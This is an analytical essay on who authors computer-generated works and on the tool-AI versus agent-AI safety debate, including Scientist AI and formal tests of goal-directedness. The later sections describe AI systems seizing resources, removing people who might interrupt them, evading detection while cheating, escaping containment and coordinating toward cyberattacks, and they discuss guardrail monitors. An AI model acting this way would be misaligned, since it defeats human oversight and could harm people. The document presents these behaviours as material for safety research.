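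A better reason for the result is that the player's choices affected few of the features in dispute. Players couldn't change Pac-Man's shape, the maze or the rules by which the ghosts moved. They did choose their route through the maze, but Artic hadn't copied any particular player's route. The decision would be harder to apply to a game in which players construct buildings they have designed, because somebody might copy one of those buildings.

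The British case, *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), involved section 9(3). Nova made a coin-operated pool game called *Pocket Money* and sued the makers of two others. Justice David Kitchin treated each picture on the screen as an artistic work. The program assembled each one from stored images of the balls, table and cue according to the state of play, so the player's shot affected where everything appeared.

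Kitchin held that the author was the game's designer, Mr Jones, who had devised the appearance of the elements, worked out the rules for combining them and written the program. If the pictures were computer-generated works, Jones would still be the author, because he had made the arrangements necessary for creating them. The player had only played the game, contributing no artistic skill or labour and making none of those arrangements. Nova still lost, because the other companies had taken general ideas and not the way Jones expressed them. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2007.

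Players satisfy the intervention criterion better than anyone else in these cases, because they watch the result and keep correcting it. The courts gave this almost no weight. A pool player moves a ball to pot it, not to compose a picture. Kitchin's reference to artistic skill suggests that the player's purpose mattered to him as well.

Kitchin applied section 9(3) in favour of the programmer over the user, whereas the UK Government's view in 2026 is that the person who makes the arrangements with a general-purpose AI system is usually whoever typed the prompt. The two results are compatible if the question is who did more to determine the particular output. Jones designed the balls and the table, while the engineers who built an image model did not plan a user's picture of a wedding cake. But typing three words is a very small arrangement, and the engineers or the company that paid for the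 model could argue that their arrangements were just as necessary.

### Telephone directories and the autopilot

Australia had no equivalent of section 9(3), so a work without a human author had no copyright there. Telstra therefore lost its claim to copyright in the country's telephone directories, the White Pages and Yellow Pages, which it produced with its subsidiary Sensis. The two companies had sued a rival publisher, the Phone Directories Company, for copying from the directories. Employees collected, entered and checked subscribers' details, but a computer system did most of the compiling, selecting and ordering the entries according to stored rules.

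In *Telstra v Phone Directories* (2010), three appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that the directories had no copyright. Justice Nye Perram, who discussed the computer most fully, accepted that a program is a tool and that the person controlling it will ordinarily be the author. But he required that person to direct or shape the work's material form, meaning the arrangement of words on the page. A user who doesn't control that form isn't the author, he wrote, just as a plane on autopilot is flying itself.

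CONTU had said that the author is the person who employs the computer. Perram asked what that person controls, which is a better question, and his answer can vary with the software. Someone who types a letter in a word processor shapes every sentence, but the Telstra employees supplied facts, which nobody can own, and the system gave the directory its form.

The autopilot comparison is less exact than it seems. A pilot who engages the autopilot has normally chosen the altitude and heading, and could rightly say that the plane went to Sydney because of those choices. The pilot doesn't choose each small movement of the controls. Perram's conclusion therefore depends on which features the copyright claim concerns. Telstra claimed copyright in the selection and arrangement of the entries, which it had left to the system.

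Telstra probably could not have gained much by relying on the people who set the rules. They controlled the arrangement in advance, as Clark controlled the grammar of his machine's verses, but the rules for a telephone directory left little room for expression. Readers expect names in alphabetical order, and a person who tells a computer to sort them that way is no more creative than a clerk who does it by hand. Telstra's case was weak both because the work was automated and because the task was routine.

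In Britain, Telstra could have argued that it made the arrangements necessary to create the directory, but it would still have had to explain how a directory with no human author could be original.

### The "lion's share" of the work

So far the programmer and the user had mostly been on the same side, or the user hadn't claimed anything. In three American cases, the owner of a program claimed copyright in what other people had made with it.

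The first, *Torah Soft v. Drosnin* (2001), involved a program that searches the Hebrew Bible for hidden words spelled by letters at equal intervals, such as every fiftieth letter, and displays the results in a grid. Its maker, Torah Soft, sued Michael Drosnin, who wrote the bestseller *The Bible Code*, over his use of such grids. The federal trial court in New York said that copyright in a program may extend to its output if the program does the "lion's share" of the work and the user's role is so marginal that the output reflects the program's contents.

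A person using the Torah Soft program types a word and has no say in where its letters appear, so the program does nearly all the work. Torah Soft still lost its copyright claim, because the letters came from the Bible and the company had added too little of its own in preparing the text and setting it out in a plain grid. Even when a program does nearly all the work, its owner has no copyright in the output if it contains no original expression.

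The plaintiff in *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017) sold a program for producing detailed drawings and models of a building's steel parts. Unigate supplied such files to American customers and had contractors in China prepare them. Design Data alleged that the contractors used unauthorised copies of the program, and claimed that its copyright in the program also covered the drawings. The federal appeals court in California assumed, without deciding, that a program's copyright can sometimes cover its output, but held that Design Data hadn't shown that the program did most of the work or that the users' contribution was marginal. Design Data could continue with a separate claim that Unigate had copied the program itself.

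In *Rearden v. Disney* (2018), the disputed output was a record of an actor's facial movements. Rearden claimed to own MOVA Contour, a system film-makers use to animate computer-generated characters. An actor wears make-up that glows in a fine random pattern, several cameras record the performance, and the program works out how each point on the face moves. Animators can then transfer the movements to a character, such as the Beast in Disney's 2017 film *Beauty and the Beast*. A contractor had used the system for Disney, and Rearden argued that its copyright in the program extended to the recorded movements and so to the characters based on them.

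Rearden said that the program did all the work in producing these files. Judge Jon Tigar disagreed and dismissed the claim. He did not think the contribution of the actor and the director was marginal. If the actor had frowned instead of smiling, the file would have recorded a frown. Rearden went on to pursue other claims about the copying of the program.

Tigar's decision is right under the control criterion, but "the lion's share of the work" states the point poorly. MOVA Contour does an enormous amount of work if measured by calculation, and no actor could plot thousands of moving points by hand. The Meshwerks employees also worked long hours, but that did not give them a copyright in the shape of a car. It is more useful to ask which features of the output depend on the programmer's choices and which on other people's. In this respect MOVA Contour is like a camera, whose manufacturer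 has no share in the expression on a sitter's face.

The test also compares only a program with its user, but in *Rearden* the contractor's technicians operated the program, not the actor or the director. A user also doesn't become an author just because the program's owner loses. The contractors in *Design Data* may have owned some of the content of their drawings, but steel detailers work from an engineer's design, so the engineer would have supplied much of that content.

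## The debate over tool AI and agent AI, 2011 to 2026

The programs in these lawsuits did nothing until somebody ran them. AI alignment researchers have worried more about programs that keep acting on their own, so they have asked which decisions people should leave to a machine, but have seldom asked who owns what it makes.

Their central fear is a capable system that pursues a goal nobody meant to give it. People can state a goal badly, and training can produce a goal that looks right in tests but leads to different behavior in use. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a system reasons to gather resources and to protect itself, since it can't achieve the goal once someone switches it off. If a program only makes suggestions, a badly stated goal seems to lead to nothing worse than a bad suggestion.

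### Karnofsky's two procedures

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up this possibility while assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied how to make advanced AI "friendly". In a published exchange with Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions couldn't simply report them (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

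He developed the idea in a critique of the institute in 2012. The relevant part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, contrasts two procedures:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given the data D | Calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given the data D |
| 2 | Report A clearly, with its likely results and other actions that score well | Carry out A |

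Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can change the settings, ask again or ignore the advice. Karnofsky saw no single quantity that the whole program maximised, so he thought it had "no reason to try to 'trick' me".

Suppose the program finds routes of 35, 40 and 50 minutes. A driver who sees all three may take the 40-minute route because it passes a friend's house. A driverless car using the agent procedure takes the 35-minute route. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the driver can act on reasons that P doesn't include.

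Karnofsky thought almost all software could work as a tool. For example, Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could have displayed its best answers with their scores instead of speaking a single answer. He therefore expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, to be a tool by default.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was usually either a confined agent with goals of its own or an agent whose goal was to answer helpfully. Such a system might gain something by influencing its users, perhaps by steering them towards easier questions. Karnofsky's tool had no goal beyond the calculation it was performing, so there was nothing to confine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, counts both a non-agent tool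 and an agent restricted to answering questions as oracles, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that even a tool AI, if general, would be an "enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. He claimed that the danger would come from the user.

He also described how people could give up decisions gradually. A tool that needed more data would suggest how to collect it, and a person would approve the suggestion. Once certain kinds of suggestion had proved reliable, the programmers could let the tool act on those without approval. Each such change seems sensible by itself, but programmers who made enough of them would end up with an agent.

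The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique. He told Karnofsky that some of the complaints were correct and that others, including the point about tools, were mistaken but the institute had never answered them clearly in writing.

### Searching for plans and explaining them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in 2012 that a useful tool would be much harder to build safely than the word "report" suggests. A program can't examine every possible plan for curing a disease, so it has to search selectively. To find better plans than people do, it might have to do original research and write its own programs. He compared this to work on the Rubik's Cube, where researchers took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a computer method that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Running ordinary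 human planning on a faster machine could not have produced that method.

The user must then understand the answer. A chess computer may recommend a pawn move because of billions of positions it has examined, and listing them would not help the user understand the move. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but biologists might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers could make the tool choose explanations that people understand, but they would have to define a good explanation, and Yudkowsky thought the obvious definitions would go wrong. He borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

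This happens only if the program scores an answer by what happens after the patient reads it. It could instead score each treatment by what would happen if the patient took it, and then print the scores. The same is true of a route planner. Hiding a slower road does not improve the score if P is the speed of a route. But if P is how soon the driver arrives after looking at the screen, leaving out a slow, pretty coast road does improve it, because some drivers would have taken that road.

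Yudkowsky's example therefore shows that a tool can fail in the same way as an agent, but not that every tool must. His objection is harder to answer for plans that nobody can check, because the tool has to leave most of such a plan out of its explanation and somebody has to decide what it may omit.

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". A superintelligent tool's best plan might be a long series of emails, payments and computer commands whose purpose nobody could work out. People would have to choose between summaries of such plans, without knowing whether the summaries were fair.

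Armstrong also imagined a plan to kill everyone, one person at a time. An agent could start at once, but people following a tool's instructions would stop after the first deaths, so the plan would fail. A tool that took this into account would give its highest rank to plans that people would not want to stop until it was too late. This again depends on what P measures. A tool that assumed people would follow every plan to the end would not rank such plans any higher. Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an unconfined agent. The example suggests a larger advantage, at least for plans with recognisable steps, because people choose the plan and can reconsider at every step.

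### Dangerous plans found by search

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what a tool AI might do before it reports a result. He supposed that a programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. If powerful software also planned its own search, including what data to gather and how to use its computers, it would begin to seem "less like a mere tool and more like an agent" (quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*). The software might find that the surest way to solve the problem begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. If it carried out this plan during the search, people would have no chance to reject it, because they were supposed to decide afterward.

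Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could more easily see which criteria would determine its behaviour.

Bostrom's argument requires the software both to find a dangerous plan and to have some means of carrying it out. A program that searches fixed data on a fixed computer can find a plan to seize other machines without being able to seize them. Karnofsky had described roughly this kind of tool, with its data fixed in advance. But a tool for difficult research would be more useful if it could run experiments, look things up and request more computing power, and each of these gives the search a way to affect the world. Bostrom's warning is therefore much stronger for tools with such access. People can reduce the risk by approving the search's actions as well as its final recommendation.

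### Why people might prefer agents

Tallinn's simpler objection, in 2011, was that anyone could connect a tool to a "master" program that would repeatedly query it for the best action and carry out the answer. In his example, the master program queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The tool only answers queries, but the two programs together are an agent. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy to build, but doubted that people would want to. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though driverless taxis have since proved him wrong.

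Branwen's essay explains why people find agents tempting. A person who approves each action takes time, and this limits how much a faster machine can help. If the person takes a fraction h of the original time and the machine's share of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If h is one half, a machine that becomes ten times faster makes the process about 1.8 times faster, and no machine can make it more than twice as fast. Branwen's example is automated share trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't.

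People may also stop adding much to the result. In chess competitions for human-computer teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the players mostly picked from moves that the computer suggested. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. A person who only adds errors has the formal power to decide but no good reason to use it. This argument is strongest for games and trading, where success has a clear measure, and weaker where a good result depends partly on the person's own wishes, as in choosing a route past a friend's house.

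Branwen also argues that agents learn better. Many examples in a fixed collection teach a program nothing, but a program that chooses its next experiment can concentrate on what it doesn't know. DeepMind first trained its Go program AlphaGo to predict moves in records of human games. It became superhuman after it played against itself and tried positions that those records didn't contain. Branwen offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools: an agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do anything a tool can, and more when acting helps.

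The proof assumes that the agent learns when to refrain, which is what people who fear agents doubt. Branwen also uses "action" broadly, to include choosing which part of a picture to examine or how long to continue a calculation. A program can make such choices without affecting anything outside the computer. AlphaGo likewise played its practice games inside a computer. The essay makes a good case that choosing what to learn from improves a system, but this doesn't show that the finished system must act in the world without permission.

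Branwen thought even Google Maps looked like a "secret agent". When many drivers follow its routes, the traffic changes, and the company presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use. Each driver can still choose a road, but nobody asks drivers what the service as a whole should increase.

In a clearer case, YouTube moved from predicting which video a viewer would watch next to choosing recommendations for their longer-term effects. A researcher on the project said this could "lead the users toward a different state". The viewer still clicks on every video, so the system is a tool by Karnofsky's second step, but YouTube has chosen a P that depends on how viewers respond.

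### Drexler's services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent. He expected companies to develop many AI services, each for a definite task, such as translating a text or designing a part. On this view, a society has general intelligence available when it can quickly develop a service for any new task. Drexler argued that developers can automate much of this development, including the improvement of AI itself, without a program that rewrites its own code to pursue its own goals.

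Drexler's services may act, so they are not all tools in Karnofsky's sense. Their safety comes from limits on each service's task, time and resources. People decide which services to develop and how to connect them, and they can compare proposals from competing services before choosing one.

Drexler's proposal is weakest where the services connect. Suppose a bakery uses separate services to plan its advertising, make the pictures and buy the space. If the baker approves the plan before anyone spends money, the baker makes a real decision. If each service passes its result straight to the next, the baker has decided only to advertise, and the three together work much like an agent. The proposal shows that the work doesn't require such an agent, but it gives the baker no reason to keep stopping the process to give approval. Drexler nevertheless predicted that narrower systems would win economically,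 whereas Branwen forecast the opposite.

### How the predictions fared

The large language models of the early 2020s at first seemed to support Karnofsky's view. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could write on almost any subject, but it only produced text for a person to read and use. It was general without being very agentic, a combination that many of his critics had thought unlikely. Such models also handled ordinary requests better than Yudkowsky's reply would suggest. Nobody had to define a good recipe mathematically, because the models had learned from human writing much of what people mean by one.

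Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, took part in the 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn. He said the institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would most likely not apply at all. He was partly right, since nobody built these models by writing down a goal, but the problem of unintended goals came back when companies trained the models further.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* how a language model acquires goals. A model that only reproduces the patterns of human text does not prefer one state of the world to another. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which makes it more goal-directed. Even without this training, a model given a prompt that describes an agent's aims will write what a person with those aims might have written next.

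Training on ratings also brought a milder version of Armstrong's problem. Branwen notes that OpenAI had difficulty getting good ratings for GPT-3 and GPT-4 because raters were easily convinced by fluent but wrong answers. A model trained on such ratings learns to produce answers that raters accept, whether or not they are true. These were ordinary errors rather than deliberate deception, but they show that human approval is a poor check when the person can't judge the answer.

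By 2026 companies were widely using language models as agents. The usual arrangement closely resembles Tallinn's master program. Software prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result to the model and repeats. Tallinn and Branwen were therefore right that people would turn tools into agents, and Karnofsky was wrong that they would have little temptation to do so. But he was right that software can often work either way, since the same model can still answer a question and leave the rest to the user.

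Drexler's forecast was partly right. People use AI largely as a service, one task at a time, but companies often supply many services from one general model instead of developing a narrow system for each.

The events of 2026 also gave Bostrom's warning some support. In September Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had recently escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. Some had coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Escaping containment to complete a task resembles the unorthodox plans that Bostrom expected a search to find. But these systems already had permission and the means to act, so the incidents are good evidence that agents can take dangerous shortcuts but much weaker evidence that a system which only reports would do the same.

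### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop modern neural networks, has led the most ambitious attempt to revive non-agentic AI. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build what he calls Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*).

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper describes agency as resting on three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

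- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions available to a system.
- Goal-directedness is the tendency to prefer some outcomes and pursue them.

They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goals to cause the disasters they fear. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very few affordances and no goals. This goes further than Karnofsky's proposal, in which the AI would not carry out a plan but would still search for whatever maximised P. Other researchers have tried to define goal-directedness mathematically.

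The proposed system has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and uses the theories, weighted by their probability, to estimate the probability of Y given X. For example, the system might estimate a 0.7 probability that a patient with certain symptoms (X) has a particular disease (Y), and a doctor would then decide on the treatment.

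The main safety argument is that only one probability is correct, given the theories and the data. A perfectly trained system would have to give that number, so it couldn't choose a different one to influence the doctor. Bengio and colleagues admit that a real network would only approximate the correct number. They expect more computing power to bring it closer, whereas they think more computing power makes agents more dangerous. Their argument depends on the remaining errors being harmless and not consistently favouring some outcome.

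Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that a candidate will win may persuade some voters to stay home, so more than one forecast might come true if the system published it. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or its answer has no effect. This removes the advantage of a self-fulfilling forecast but can make the answer less useful. A traffic forecast that assumes nobody will see it will be wrong once thousands of drivers see it and change their routes. Critics have also doubted that a system could predict the world well without being able to model itself.

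Tallinn's objection still applies, and Bengio and colleagues accept it. Someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. They propose using a second copy of the system to estimate the probability that an answer would cause harm, and to block the answer if that probability exceeded a set limit. They add that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

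The same guardrail could supervise agents that other companies build. It would estimate the harm from each action an agent proposed, then allow or block the action. People would decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, but nobody would have to review individual actions. Setting the limit is difficult because one that looks strict for a single action can be far too loose for a system that runs continuously. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm is about 63 percent.

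LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By September 2026 it had also received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported. In July 2026 LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for a system that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. The case was meant to address the danger that training a system to imitate people and achieve results gives it hidden goals its designers didn't intend. Such a case can show that safety follows from certain assumptions about training, but in November 2026 work on building a capable system that satisfies them was still under way.

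Agents now do scientific research too. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from a research idea to a finished paper on its own. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at a machine learning conference in 2025, and *Nature* published the research on the system in March 2026. Bengio and colleagues, whose own system has a confusingly similar name, believe that discovery doesn't require this much autonomy. Their system could estimate which experiment would be most informative, and a scientist could decide whether to run it. The workshop paper shows that an agent can do research, but not whether Bengio's system would do it worse. Branwen's argument about speed suggests that it would at least be slower.

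### Aguirre's case for tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to prevent companies from building them. A system with only one or two of these properties can be an acceptable tool. A driverless car chooses and carries out its own actions, which makes it an agent in Karnofsky's terms, but Aguirre could accept it because it can't do much except drive.

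On the website Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes combining limited AI systems with ordinary software. Some components might be impossible to understand from the inside, but none would be close to AGI on its own. Only the combination would be both general and highly capable, and people could monitor what passed between the parts. The proposal resembles Drexler's services, except that Aguirre wants a guarantee of meaningful human control and doesn't rely on the market to keep the parts separate.

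Critics of such plans argue that a world cautious enough to give up powerful agents would already have slowed down, and that the leading companies have little reason to agree. Bengio and colleagues answer a similar worry by arguing that governments will find it easier to restrict agents if people can get many of the same benefits more safely. That is plausible for medical research, where a doctor or scientist can review a proposal before anyone acts on it. It is less plausible for share trading or warfare, where waiting for human review can mean losing to a rival that skips it.

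A guarantee of human control also has to cover how people use the system. Branwen reports signs that work pressure was turning the American military's drone operators into rubber stamps. They still approved each decision, as Karnofsky's procedure requires, but an operator without the time or information to refuse a decision has little control over it.

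## Formal tests for whether a system is an agent, 2018 to 2026

A government that wanted to restrict AI agents would need a way to tell which systems are agents. Several groups of researchers have proposed tests since 2018. Most of these tests build on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked which kind of explanation best predicts what a system will do.

### Dennett's stances

Dennett described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Someone who takes the design stance assumes it will work as its makers intended, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given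 its beliefs.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses examples from Dennett to illustrate the choice between describing a system as a device and describing it as an agent. Newton's physics explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because two descriptions of it are about equally simple: it turns on the heating below a set temperature, or it tries to keep the room near that temperature. A game-playing computer is at the other extreme. One of AlphaGo's networks, for example, can play Go well without searching ahead, and saying that it is trying to win is far simpler than describing it mechanically with a huge list of numbers.

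An image model resembles that network. Nobody could predict its picture of a wedding cake from its billions of numbers, but a person who assumes that the model is trying to match the prompt can predict that the cake will have tiers. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of such an explanation is at least good evidence that a system really is an intentional agent. This evidence is weak for the image model because the design stance works just as well. Someone who knows that engineers built the model to produce pictures that match prompts can predict the tiers without supposing that the model wants anything.

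### A calculation with Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and turn the choice between the other two into a calculation. Their "device" hypotheses map inputs directly to outputs, such as "turn when there is a wall ahead". Their "agent" hypotheses name something that the system optimises, such as getting to a target quickly. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each kind of hypothesis from how well it predicted the system's behaviour. If both kinds start out equally likely,

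P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses taken together, and D is its probability under the device hypotheses.

A simplified illustration, with invented numbers, shows how this works. An object makes ten moves on a grid, all to the east. The device hypotheses are four fixed headings, and the agent hypotheses are 25 places that the object might be trying to reach. Each move follows the correct hypothesis with probability 0.9. Suppose that only one heading and one goal fit the moves:

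- Device: 0.9^10 / 4 ≈ 0.087
- Agent: 0.9^10 / 25 ≈ 0.014

Both hypotheses predicted every move equally well, but there were 25 possible goals and only four possible headings. The probability that the object is a device is therefore about 86 percent.

Now suppose an obstacle blocks the way, and the object steps north to get round it and later steps south again. Two of the ten moves depart from the heading. If the other three directions share the remaining probability of 0.1 equally, the heading scores 0.9^8 × 0.033^2 / 4, or about 0.00012. All ten moves still fit the goal, because the detour is now the shortest route, so the goal still scores 0.014, more than a hundred times the heading's score.

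In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react to what was in front of it and to its last move, which allows about 280 trillion sets of fixed reactions. An agent tried to reach one of the balloons.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
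| Following the walls | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then going to another | Agent, if agents can change goals | More than 100 trillion to 1 |
| Moving at random | Device | 12 to 1 |

The wandering route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the difficulty of reaching the balloon outweighed the wasted steps. Random movement fits neither the agent nor the device hypothesis well, but the calculation allows only those two options, so it still favours the device.

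The wall-following result also complicates the simplified example, because a device that can react to walls might explain the detour as well as a goal does. Whether the system is judged to be an agent therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their probability subjective.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe can look as if its goal is to stop the water, even though it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

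In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter can make left the better choice by putting the cheese there most of the time, or by changing the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the mouse learns this over repeated trials and starts choosing left, it is an agent under the definition.

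A further experiment can separate the mouse's goal from its means. The experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops reacting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will still switch the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They draw the same distinction for AI systems that learn by trial and error. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy generally can't adapt because nothing updates it any more.

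An image model can be divided in the same way. Suppose that screens began to show every picture as a negative, so that a white cake looked black. A model in use would still produce the same picture from the same prompt and seed, so by itself it is not an agent. If the developer trained it further on ratings from people using those screens, it would learn to produce negatives, which the screens would turn back into ordinary pictures, so that training process would be an agent. Training that only teaches a network to remove noise from existing pictures would not respond to the screens, though it would respond if engineers changed how they scored the network's predictions. A user who wanted a white cake might respond by asking for a black one, so the user and the model together can pass a test that the model alone fails.

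A system can also adapt without further training. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton and colleagues' definition and point out that a language model adjusts to the conversation so far while the numbers it learned in training stay the same. If a model learns halfway through a task that a command deletes files instead of saving them, it may stop using the command. An image system such as T2I-Copilot, which inspects its own pictures and tries again, could adapt similarly.

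The causal test can reveal goals that designers meant to exclude. Some researchers had proposed a recommendation service that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. The service would seem to gain nothing by changing people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers commonly build such models from past clicks, which reflect how people react to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the service's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the service would still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

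### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision,

MEG = the highest average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)] for any value of β

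Here a is the action the system takes, n is the number of actions available, and p(a) is the probability of that action under the hypothesis that the system pursues the goal. The hypothesis makes p(a) proportional to e^(β × the expected value of a), where β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. When β is zero, the system acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more consistently. Because the measure uses whichever β fits best, a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

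Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting value of β is ln 2, which gives the right move a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average of ln p(a) is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing it is −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly.

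MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. An agent that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4, and the score fell almost to zero as random moves became more common. They then added goal squares to make the goal easier for an agent that always chose the best move. Its score was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. When many policies do well at a goal, success is weaker evidence that the agent was deliberately pursuing it. When the method inferred the goal instead of being given it, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of those squares predicted its route better than the original goal did.

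The score also depends on which goals researchers consider. A system that always reacts in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model against its own text would reveal little. The same is true of measuring an image model against its own pixels. Testing how well the goal of matching the prompt predicts the pictures would be more useful, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a match.

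### Tests on language models

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with a different score:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

In an invented example, stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres, and a model can measure blocks well enough to build one of 17 centimetres. If it builds a tower of 16 centimetres, its GD is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

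The researchers had eight models build towers from three to five simulated blocks. Each measurement of a block was inaccurate, but the models could repeat it any number of times. The researchers estimated the models' abilities by testing them on separate parts of the task, such as finding the height of one block. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. Far more capable agents have appeared since these tests in spring 2025, so the scores are out of date.

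Everitt and colleagues measure effort towards a goal that someone else has set. A model that worked hard towards a different goal could therefore score low, although alignment researchers would regard it as dangerously goal-directed. MEG could in principle detect such a goal, if researchers thought to include it among the goals they tested.

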